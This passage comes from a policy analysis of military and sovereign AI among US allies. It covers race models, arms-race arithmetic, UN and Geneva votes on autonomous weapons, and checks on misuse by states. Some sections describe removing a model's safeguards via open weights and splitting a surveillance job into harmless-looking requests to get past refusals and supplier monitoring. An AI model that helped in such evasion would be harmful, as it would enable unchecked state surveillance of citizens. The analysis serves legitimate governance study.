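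- **Everyone knows everyone's capability.** The leader takes just enough risk to stop the runner-up from overtaking it. Its safety level is its lead divided by enmity, again with a limit of 1. Extra teams tend to narrow the lead, so on average they raise the danger. A newcomer that is behind both of the top two changes nothing.
- **Each team knows only its own capability.** Weak teams take the most risk. An extra team raises the danger when differences in skill are small. When they are large it lowers the danger, because the winner is more likely to be a capable team that doesn't need to gamble.

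At an enmity of 1, the model's equations give the following chances of disaster. With a maximum capability of 1, dropping all precautions helps a developer as much as the largest possible advantage in skill. With a maximum of 6, an advantage in skill can help far more.

| What teams know | Maximum capability 1: two teams → three | Maximum capability 6: two teams → three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% → 67% | 0% → 0% |
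| Everyone's capability | 67% → 75% | 16% → 22% |
| Only their own capability | 67% → 75% | 3.7% → 3.1% |

When teams know only their own capability, the effect of adding a third team reverses at a maximum capability of about 5. These figures come from simple assumptions and don't predict anything about real companies.

The case where every team knows every other team's capability seems the closest of the three to reality, because developers publish test results, although they can keep a new model secret for a while. Mistral's chief executive says it is still behind the American leaders, so in this model of the race it adds no danger until it gets near the front. If it catches up, the leaders will have one more reason to hurry, but several companies are already near the front. When teams differ little in skill, a third team raises the chance of disaster by about 8 percentage points, but a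 seventh raises it by only about 2.

The model also assumes the same enmity between all teams. An American developer would presumably rather lose to Mistral than to a Chinese company, so it should be less tempted to take risks when competing with the French company. The disaster in the model is an accident with a new technology, so the model leaves out the danger that armies building up against each other will end up fighting.

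In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a single public-private partnership, which would mean fewer separate teams. He thinks this could be less adversarial and more peaceful than separate projects run by big technology companies or individual states. Members would get access to advanced chips, and the plan's last phase would be reaching agreements with adversaries.

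The plan depends on allies trusting American leadership, which is harder in 2026 than it was in 2024. Washington has since excluded one of its own developers from defense work and temporarily blocked foreigners from using that company's best models. China might also find one large Western project more threatening than several small ones. But Belfield also points out that if training costs keep rising as they have, only the richest companies and states will be able to afford a frontier model. Most of the national programs would then drop out, which could make a treaty unnecessary.

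### An ally in Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, described arms races with equations in the 1930s. In his model, a country spends more on arms when its rival does and when it has a lasting grievance, and the cost limits its spending. The numbers in the following example are only illustrative.

Suppose two rivals each spend 10 plus half of what the other spends. Both settle at 20, since 10 plus half of 20 is 20. One of them, the leader, then gains an ally that spends a fixed 2. The rival counts the ally's forces together with the leader's, so it raises its own spending by half of 2, to 21.

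If the leader reacts only to the rival, it raises its spending by half of the rival's increase, to 20.5. The rival responds again, and the increases shrink until the leader settles at 20.7 and the rival at 21.3. If the leader instead cuts its spending by 2 because the ally is now contributing, the two together still spend 20 and the rival has no reason to change its spending.

| | Leader | Ally | Rival | Total |
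|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ally | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Leader reacts only to the rival | 20.7 | 2 | 21.3 | 44 |
| Leader cuts its spending by 2 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 40 |

In the middle row, the ally's 2 leads the other two countries to spend another 2 between them. A small program adds this little to a race only if the main rivals don't react strongly to each other. If each rival spent nine-tenths of the other's level plus 10, both would spend 100 before the ally's program began, and the ally's 2 would lead them to spend another 18 between them. If each matched the other's spending and added 10, their spending would keep rising indefinitely.

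Economists have studied whether alliance leaders make such cuts. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser argued in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) that an alliance's deterrence protects every member, whoever pays for it. Small members therefore tend to leave most of the cost to the largest one. When small members spend more, the largest can spend less, as in the last row of the table.

Later economists, including Todd Sandler, objected that much military spending mainly benefits the country that pays for it. A country's coast guard, for example, does little for its allies, so they have no reason to cut their own forces in response.

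Allied spending on sovereign AI seems mostly to be the kind that doesn't replace American spending. France pays extra for models that would still work if the United States refused to help. This does almost nothing to protect Americans, so it gives the United States little reason to spend less on its own AI. Drones that could defend Poland, by contrast, might allow the Pentagon to keep fewer forces in Europe.

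The budgets fit the middle row of the table better than the last row. The Pentagon asked for far more money for drones and computing while Europe and Japan were also rearming, although Congress has enacted little of that request. This evidence is weak because the allied sums are too small for anyone to detect their effect on the American total.

Causation may also run the other way, with allies spending more because they expect the United States to do less for them. In 2025, under heavy American pressure, NATO members agreed to raise defense and related spending to 5% of GDP by 2035. If the Pentagon then moves forces from Europe to Asia, Russia could face about the same total military strength as before while China faces more. Higher allied spending could then leave the arms race with Russia unchanged and worsen the one with China.

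### Votes on autonomous weapons and military AI

The allies have a stronger claim to restraint in their diplomacy than in their budgets. The table shows how the United States and the eight allied states have voted at the United Nations. The 2023 and October 2026 votes took place in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, and the others in the full Assembly.

| Resolution | For–against–abstaining | United States | Allied states |
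|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164–5–8 | Neither opposed nor abstained | UAE abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Against | None opposed or abstained |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Against | None opposed or abstained |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118–9–44 | Against | France and UK against |
| Autonomous weapons, October 2026 | 163–5–9 | Against | None opposed |

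The United Nations summary of the 2023 vote doesn't list the United States among the opponents or abstainers. Two years later, the United States voted against a resolution on the same subject, alongside Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The resolution only encouraged further talks "with a view to future negotiations". The present contrast is therefore mainly due to a change in American policy, which another administration could reverse.

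The United States has also become more openly competitive. In its 2025 national security strategy, the Trump administration promised that America would dominate autonomous weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

Allied votes on these resolutions mean less than they appear to, though, because the resolutions are not binding and a country under American protection can support limits on weapons while relying on an ally that keeps those weapons. The small alliance members that Olson and Zeckhauser describe save money by relying on a larger ally, and a government can also protect its reputation this way.

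The resolution on nuclear command demanded that humans keep control over these systems, including those that use AI. France and Britain, which have their own nuclear weapons, voted against it, as did the United States and Russia. France and Britain had already promised in a 2022 joint statement with Washington to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so they evidently objected to something other than the principle, perhaps to the Assembly making demands about their arsenals. They still preferred their own promise to an outside rule, as Washington does for autonomous weapons.

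Poland and Türkiye abstained in a December 2025 vote on autonomous weapons, although both are in NATO. Poland borders Russian territory and Ukraine, and Türkiye is one of the world's largest exporters of armed drones. A country's enemies and its arms industry probably explain its vote better than its alliance with the United States does.

The allies and the United States also disagreed at the February 2026 summit on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain. About 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a non-binding declaration. Press reports named Britain, Canada, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine among them. The United States and China both declined, and their refusal probably made other countries hesitate too, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. Both countries had endorsed the first summit's statement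 in 2023.

The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a "prisoner's dilemma". Each country is better off with unrestricted military AI whatever its rivals do, but all of them might be better off if everyone accepted limits. Endorsing the declaration was a small step out of this dilemma. It required little of a country, but most of those present still declined, so the allied endorsements have some significance.

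### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Accepting binding rules was a harder test for the allies. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as incendiaries and mines. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade and met from 16 November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating rules on them.

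US allies had done much of the preparation for an agreement on autonomous weapons. The Netherlands chaired the expert group that drafted its possible elements. In September 2025, 42 states called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). On 22 October 2026, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, asked for a strict mandate with 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Britain did not join them (Bot Mutiny, *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons*, 2026, summarizing a Guardian report). The United States wanted non-binding guidelines and planned to take five years to draft them (International Business Times UK, *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*).

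Russia held up the conference on its first day by objecting to observers, including the European Union and civil society groups. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* reported that campaigners suspected Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. The talks ended on 21 November with a compromise under which experts will spend two years developing an "instrument" and then recommend whether it should be legally binding (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026)).

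Reports disagree about what France and Germany wanted by the end of the talks. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which again relies on the Guardian, lists them with Britain, Japan and South Korea among the countries that resisted a binding law. That contradicts France and Germany's position a month earlier, and it fits poorly with the same summary's statement that European and NATO states supported or were willing to accept a new protocol. HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that France sought support for a mix of binding and non-binding measures. Diplomats could have described that as either resistance or support, depending on whether they wanted a full treaty or none. The evidence that Britain resisted a binding law is more consistent, since Britain also stayed out of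 the October appeal.

The conference is some evidence against the worry that more national AI programs mean more governments to restrain. Russia did most of the obstructing, and even without Russia, the conference could not have agreed to more than the United States would accept. Under a consensus rule, a country can block a treaty whether or not it has an AI program, so the number of programs wasn't the main obstacle. The worry could still prove right later. If Japan, South Korea and Britain did resist binding rules, a growing defense AI industry may already be making them less willing to accept limits.

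States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could also negotiate one elsewhere, without the countries that object. They did this for cluster munitions in 2008, as Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* notes. US allies including Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Japan accepted that binding ban, while the United States, Russia, China, South Korea and Ukraine stayed out. But an autonomous weapons treaty with the same members would not cover the largest arsenals and would do little to slow a race between the United States and China.

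Allies can also change their minds about such limits. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states accepted the treaty banning anti-personnel mines when an attack seemed unlikely, but have left it because they fear a Russian invasion. The Geneva experts have until 2028 to produce their text. By then several allied armies will have more AI-guided drones in service and more experience with them, and giving them up will be harder than promising in 2026 never to buy them would have been.

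## Whether the allied pattern makes misuse less likely

Misuse here means any unlawful or gravely harmful use of an AI model, in war or peacetime, by the state that bought it or by anyone else who obtains it. The allied pattern, in its most independent form, moves control of the model from the developer to the state. That makes misuse less likely only if courts, legislators and military rules restrain the state better than the developer would have.

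### Who might misuse a model

The state that buys the AI can do the most damage, because it has soldiers, police and records that no criminal could collect. A ministry might search private messages for signs of dissent, or let a targeting system strike people nobody has properly identified.

Military technology also spreads further than its sellers intend. In 2024 Amnesty International identified a French-made defensive system on Emirati armored vehicles in Sudan's civil war, although the UAE denies arming either side. Information is even easier to pass on. In 2021 the investigative outlet Disclose reported that Egypt had used intelligence from a French counterterrorism surveillance mission to bomb suspected smugglers. If a ministry shares a model or its results with an ally, the developer's contract may not cover what the ally does with them.

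Outsiders can download open weights, and closed weights can be stolen or leaked. In January 2024 a version of one of Mistral's unreleased models appeared online, and Mensch blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer. Each on-premises copy sits on the customer's computers, so every new customer adds a place from which the model can leak. Defense ministries guard their networks better than most companies do, but thieves also have more reason to steal a model tuned on secret documents.

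### Eight possible checks

Four checks depend on the company: its usage limits, the refusals it trains into the model, its monitoring of the service and objections from its employees. The other four are military law and doctrine, parliament, the courts and the press.

The table gives a rough judgment of how well each one works for military AI.

| Check | United States | France | United Kingdom | UAE |
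|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's usage limits | Weak: most suppliers accept "any lawful use", some with conditions | Weak: Mistral leaves uses to the ministry | Unclear: American suppliers' terms are mostly secret | None known for state-linked developers |
| Model refusals | Partial | Weak: the ministry can retrain open models | Partial | Weak: the state makes its own models |
| Supplier monitoring | Partial in a supplier's cloud, weak on air-gapped networks | Weak | Weak on isolated networks | None independent of the state |
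| Staff objection | Frequent, with little recent success | No well-known case | Organized at Google DeepMind | Unions and strikes illegal |
| Military law and doctrine | Published, but under revision | Published | Published | Laws of war apply; little public doctrine |
| Parliament | Strong powers, little information | Can question suppliers, but can't demand military secrets | Can question ministers; one committee sees some secrets | Advisory only |
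| Courts | Independent, but cautious about national security | Independent, with appeal to Strasbourg | Independent, with appeal to Strasbourg | Little protection against the security services |
| Press | Free | Free, with some pressure over secrets | Free, with some pressure over secrets | Controlled |

France and Britain do best in the lower half of the table. The United States has an advantage in the upper half, but it has shrunk since Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The UAE has almost no checks that its government couldn't override.

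### Mistral's position on its customers' uses

Anthropic lost its Pentagon business after insisting that its AI not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Mensch, by contrast, said in May 2026 that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business", according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). He asked who Mistral was to tell soldiers what they may do, and called people who disagree "ideologues".

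Mensch did accept one responsibility, that of choosing Mistral's customers, which at the time included the French, Singaporean and Luxembourg armed forces. Choosing carefully is a real check, but it works only before the sale. If an election later brings in a government Mistral would never have sold to, the model weights will still be on the ministry's computers.

Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) looks stricter than its chief executive's statement because it prohibits content related to "weapons development, military and warfare", but the ban covers only products on Mistral's own platform. The policy exempts all open models and any model that runs on a customer's or partner's infrastructure. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in company terms, reported in *Policy Scope Exclusion for Non-Platform Deployments* that the exemption was still in place in May 2026. A French officer could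 therefore plan an attack with a Mistral model on the ministry's network without breaking the rules, but would break them by using Mistral's public chatbot for the same purpose.

Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* let the company monitor automatically for violations, but only on its own platform. For customers' own machines, its standard terms (Mistral AI, 2026) allow one audit a year, with ten business days' notice. Customers with a limited licence must also report their quarterly use of seats, pages or computing nodes. These provisions mainly protect Mistral's revenue. The terms also require customers to tell Mistral immediately about any leak of the weights, which helps more against misuse by outsiders than by the customers themselves.

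The French ministry negotiated its own framework agreement, so the standard terms may not bind it. AMIAD seems very unlikely to let a company's auditor inspect a classified data center on ten days' notice.

The question matters more as the work moves beyond translation and office notes. In *Un véritable changement de paradigme*, an article based on an interview with a technical official at AMIAD, Thierry (2026) reports that the uses of Mistral's technology include drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running Pendragon, a robotic unit.

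### How much the developer's checks are worth

The argument against on-premises open models is that a developer can enforce only the limits it sets, and only if it can detect breaches. If it sets no limits, can't see the customer's questions and has handed over weights that the customer may retrain, then its contract, its monitoring and the model's refusals all fail as safeguards. Its employees may not even know there is something to object to. Preventing misuse then depends entirely on the state's willingness to restrain itself.

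This is right about how the technology works, but it makes the American alternative look better than it is. Most of the Pentagon's suppliers have accepted "any lawful use", and the appeals court that ruled against Anthropic treated Claude's past refusals as evidence of a supply chain risk. The presidential memo of June 2026 gave suppliers another reason to comply. It directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

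OpenAI reportedly kept more control than France leaves to Mistral. Rosen's March 2026 Oxford commentary, *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, lists restrictions on domestic mass surveillance, a ban on directing fully autonomous weapons, cloud-only deployment and cleared OpenAI engineers inside the Pentagon. Those engineers might notice misuse that nobody at Mistral would hear about. But OpenAI hasn't published the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether the company could act on what its engineers saw.

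A 2025 case gives some idea of how a supplier can limit misuse. In August, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, part of Israeli military intelligence, kept a vast store of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft employees had already been protesting for months about the company's work for Israel. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, found support for parts of the report, and in September switched off some of the unit's services.

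Microsoft could do this because the data was on its computers. If Unit 8200 had owned the machines, the company could only have complained. But Microsoft acted after learning from a newspaper what its customer was doing, and by then the unit had reportedly begun to move the recordings elsewhere. A supplier's refusal can make surveillance slower and more expensive, though a rich state with other suppliers will usually find a way to continue.

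### Whether governments or companies should decide

Mensch told AFP that a defense ministry has "considerably more legitimacy" than a technology supplier. This is a strong reply in a working democracy. A company's ethical judgment may also be worse than the government's. Admiring Anthropic's refusal means accepting that other executives can use the same power to overrule a country defending itself. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to activate his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on Russian warships.

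Rosen makes a related criticism without taking the Pentagon's side. She argues that contracts can't substitute for public rules, partly because companies and officials negotiate them in secret and under time pressure. A limit that Anthropic wins in one contract also doesn't apply to a rival's model.

But the reply assumes that someone can find out what the ministry is doing and stop it. Singapore, one of Mistral's customers, is a harder case than France. It holds elections and has capable courts, but the same party has governed since 1959, the press is fairly deferential, and the government can detain people without trial on security grounds. Its defense ministry may well have more legitimacy than Mistral, but its citizens still might not learn about a surveillance program, or be able to end it if they did.

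The UAE is an even harder case because the argument about elected governments doesn't apply there. Its Federal National Council can only advise, and the rulers of the seven emirates appoint half of its 40 members and decide who may vote for the other half. Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist whose phone was a target of commercial spyware in 2016, has been in prison since 2017, mainly for what he wrote online.

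A developer's limits would be most valuable in a country like the United Arab Emirates, where little else restrains the government. But the government can also avoid them most easily there, because it has its own Falcon models. There is no public evidence that Mistral sells to the Emirati forces. If they asked to buy, Mensch's principle would let the company decide whether to sell but give it no say in how its models were used afterwards.

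### Rules for autonomous weapons

All the countries in the table must follow the laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilians and attacks that can't distinguish them from soldiers. These laws apply to a strike whether or not an AI model proposed it. They don't specify how much of the decision a human has to make, so governments have written their own rules.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive is not a ban, though people often mistake it for one. A Pentagon official told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. It also excludes cyber weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon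 updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), although frontier models are good at attacking computers.

President Trump's June memo gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite the directive to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked Hegseth what would protect American troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgment. Mark Kelly, Arizona's other senator, added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). A statute would be much harder to rewrite than a directive. The 90 days ended in early September, and it isn't publicly clear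 what the Pentagon has changed.

Rules also need people to apply them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four of them said their requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts (see KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)). Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but no allied government has published as much about its own projects.

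French doctrine is less strict than it sounds. In 2021 the armed forces ministry's ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the government has taken the same position. But the committee defined these narrowly, as weapons that could change their own rules or mission without any human control. It accepted lethal weapons with some autonomous functions, as long as a human commander sets the target type, area and time limits. A drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself inside those limits could be acceptable.

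Britain and France don't have much stricter rules on autonomous weapons than the United States. Britain's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in selecting and attacking targets, which is hardly more specific than the American wording, and both leave the armed forces to decide what is appropriate. The clearer difference is that the American president is pressing to loosen his country's rules, while British and French leaders so far are not.

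International law is unlikely to settle the matter soon. In September 2026, American and Russian diplomats got negotiators to remove a United Nations draft's requirement that a human verify targets chosen by AI, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays a Washington Post report.

### Privacy law and export controls

The EU AI Act's exclusion of military and national security systems depends on how a system is used, so the Act applies if the police borrow a military system for ordinary criminal investigations. It also applies to the general-purpose models that Mistral sells to banks and hospitals. But most of the Act does not apply to a French intelligence service that uses such a model for national security.

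The European Convention on Human Rights protects better against surveillance. It covers France and Britain and has no general exception for national security. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk, but only if an independent body authorizes the program from the start and others supervise and review it. The court found that Britain's old system did not meet these conditions. In 2023 it ruled that people living abroad can also complain if British agencies intercept their messages in Britain.

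American protections depend more on nationality. The Constitution gives foreigners abroad little protection against American surveillance, and Rosen notes that neither Anthropic's limits nor OpenAI's terms forbid mass surveillance of them. The surveillance clause over which Anthropic risked its Pentagon business therefore did not protect Germans, for example. The Strasbourg court's weakness is that it is slow, and the British case took almost eight years.

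Export controls are supposed to stop misuse by foreign customers. The EU requires a licence to export surveillance technology if the exporter knows that the buyer may use it for repression. But this rule covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance, and general-purpose models aren't designed for that. A company would probably need a licence to sell a ministry a finished system for monitoring messages, but might not need one to sell it a chatbot that could do the same work.

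The Biden administration's short-lived chip regulation was more direct because it also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. But it exempted open weights, and export licences can do little to control files that anyone can already download.

Even when the law does apply, enforcement can be slow. The French company Amesys sold Muammar Gaddafi's Libya a system for monitoring internet traffic in 2007. French judges charged the company and several executives with complicity in torture in 2021, ten years after Gaddafi's death.

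### What Congress and other parliaments know

In a letter to Hegseth on 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the Pentagon had revealed little about its contracts with eight AI suppliers except that they allow all "lawful operational use" (Warren, 2026). She asked for the full text of the contracts. She also asked whether all eight companies had agreed to the same terms, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them language that it refused to Anthropic.

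She also asks whether the Pentagon uses AI to select targets and how it checks the results. She asks whether it analyzes bulk data about Americans, including location records that it buys, and who decides which level of human judgment is "appropriate". The department had mostly offered usage figures, such as that 1.3 million employees had written tens of millions of prompts in five months. Those figures don't show whether anyone misuses the tools.

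Warren's questions are good evidence that she didn't know the contract terms, even though she is a Democrat and a fierce critic of the administration. A member of the Armed Services Committee would hardly ask for terms she had already seen. Hegseth doesn't have to answer a letter from one senator, but Congress has much stronger powers. When Democrats take control in January 2027, their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas and attach conditions to the Pentagon's money.

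The closest French equivalent is the National Assembly's 2026 inquiry into digital dependence, which questioned Mensch under oath. Such an inquiry can demand documents and punish witnesses who refuse to appear, but it can't demand military secrets. The deputies were also more interested in dependence on American technology than in how the French army might use Mistral's.

In Britain, a House of Lords committee held an inquiry closer to Warren's concerns. It spent most of 2023 on AI in weapons and published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, that December. The committee asked the government to define autonomous weapons, so that Parliament could tell what the government was promising not to do, but the government declined. Neither inquiry obtained a supplier's contract, so on this point French and British legislators seem no better informed than American ones.

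### ChatBIT and what came after

In 2024 researchers from several Chinese institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a military chatbot meant for gathering intelligence and supporting decisions. They had built it by further training an early version of Meta's Llama on about 100,000 military dialogues. Reuters, which reported the work that November, found no confirmation that the Chinese army had put the chatbot into service. Meta said the researchers had broken its license, but the company had no way to take the model back.

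Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. ChatBIT's builders had little need to do so, because the chatbot answers questions about military documents, which Llama would not normally refuse to do.

The more recent public cases mostly involve Chinese models. In 2025 the Chinese arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology. The same year, Ukraine's cybersecurity agency found malware that used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model to write commands for searching infected computers. The agency linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military hacking group. China's army no longer needs American or French weights, so an ally that publishes a model today helps it less than Meta did in 2023.

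Closed models make this kind of misuse easier to notice, though they don't prevent it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. Anthropic detected the campaign on its own servers and banned the accounts. If the group had used a downloaded model, only the victims would have had a chance to notice.

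The risk from Mistral's open models therefore depends on whether they are better at hacking or weapons design than the Chinese models anyone can already download. If they aren't, publishing them changes little. But if Mistral catches up with the American leaders and keeps releasing its best models openly, it could give attackers capabilities they can't get elsewhere.

### A ministry that searches its citizens' messages

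Suppose a ministry wants to search its citizens' private messages for people who might organize protests. It has to obtain the messages, read them and act on the results. Language models mainly change the reading. If ten million messages arrive each day and a person needs five seconds to read each one, the ministry needs about 1,700 people working eight-hour days. At 50 tokens (word fragments) a message and an illustrative price of 20 cents per million tokens, a model could read them all for about $100 a day.

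The table shows what happens to this request under four arrangements. The first combines limits like Anthropic's with a model hosted in the supplier's cloud. In the other three, the model runs on isolated or government-owned machines.

| | United States, Anthropic's limits | United States, "any lawful use" | France, Mistral's model | UAE, Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the contract forbid it? | Yes | Only if it is unlawful | No known term | No outside supplier |
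| Would the model refuse? | Sometimes | Sometimes | Not if the ministry retrains it | Not if the state retrains it |
| Could the supplier notice? | Probably, from the volume | Probably not | No | The supplier belongs to the state |
| Who must approve access to the messages? | Usually a judge | Usually a judge | The prime minister, after an independent commission's opinion | The authorities themselves |
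| Most likely to stop it | The developer or a court | A court | The commission or a court | Nothing inside the country |

A developer with limits like Anthropic's could end the program before any judge heard about it. A model's refusals are less dependable, because a ministry can divide the work into harmless-looking pieces. A model that refuses to find dissidents may still agree to summarize a message and rate how angry it sounds. But ten million similar requests a day would be much harder to hide from the supplier.

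Under "any lawful use", whether the program could go ahead depends on how the ministry gets the data. American agencies usually need a court order to read the content of citizens' messages. They can buy location data without one, so the same project could go ahead if it tracked people's movements to protests instead. The June memo prohibits AI for "unlawful surveillance", according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, but that does not restrict surveillance that is legal. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, calls the memo's language on civil liberties "lip service".

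An agency's own rules may not help much either. The Department of Homeland Security, which handles more domestic work than the Pentagon, recently authorized its chief AI officer to waive the department's list of prohibited AI uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer can't waive the law, and the department still bans arrests and searches based only on a model's output.

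In France, Mistral would neither forbid the program nor know about it. But French intelligence services have no legal power to search the content of everyone's messages within the country. They apply to intercept particular people's messages, and an independent commission reviews each request. If the prime minister wants to go ahead against its advice, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, normally has to rule first. A government that wanted a general search would need a new law, which would be challenged before the Constitutional Council and probably the European Court of Human Rights. French citizens are therefore better protected than the lack of usage limits suggests, as long as the government follows its procedures.

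An Emirati ministry would face none of these obstacles. In 2019 the New York Times reported that the UAE was using ToTok, a popular messaging app with corporate links to G42, to follow its users' conversations. The app's makers denied it. Apple and Google removed ToTok from their stores, and the only effective check came from these foreign companies, which controlled the app's distribution. They would have much less power over a ministry that ran its own model on its own computers.

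Secrecy can defeat the French and American procedures too. The National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls for years before Edward Snowden leaked the program in 2013, and a federal appeals court did not rule it unlawful until 2015. A British tribunal found in 2016 that intelligence agencies had unlawfully collected bulk communications data for about 17 years. In France, *Le Monde* reported in 2013 that the foreign intelligence service was storing data about phone and internet traffic on doubtful legal grounds, and Parliament responded in 2015 with a law that authorized much of what the services were already doing. Exposing such a program usually takes an insider who is willing to talk, and a ministry that replaces 1,700 readers with a model on its own machines has far fewer people who could do so.
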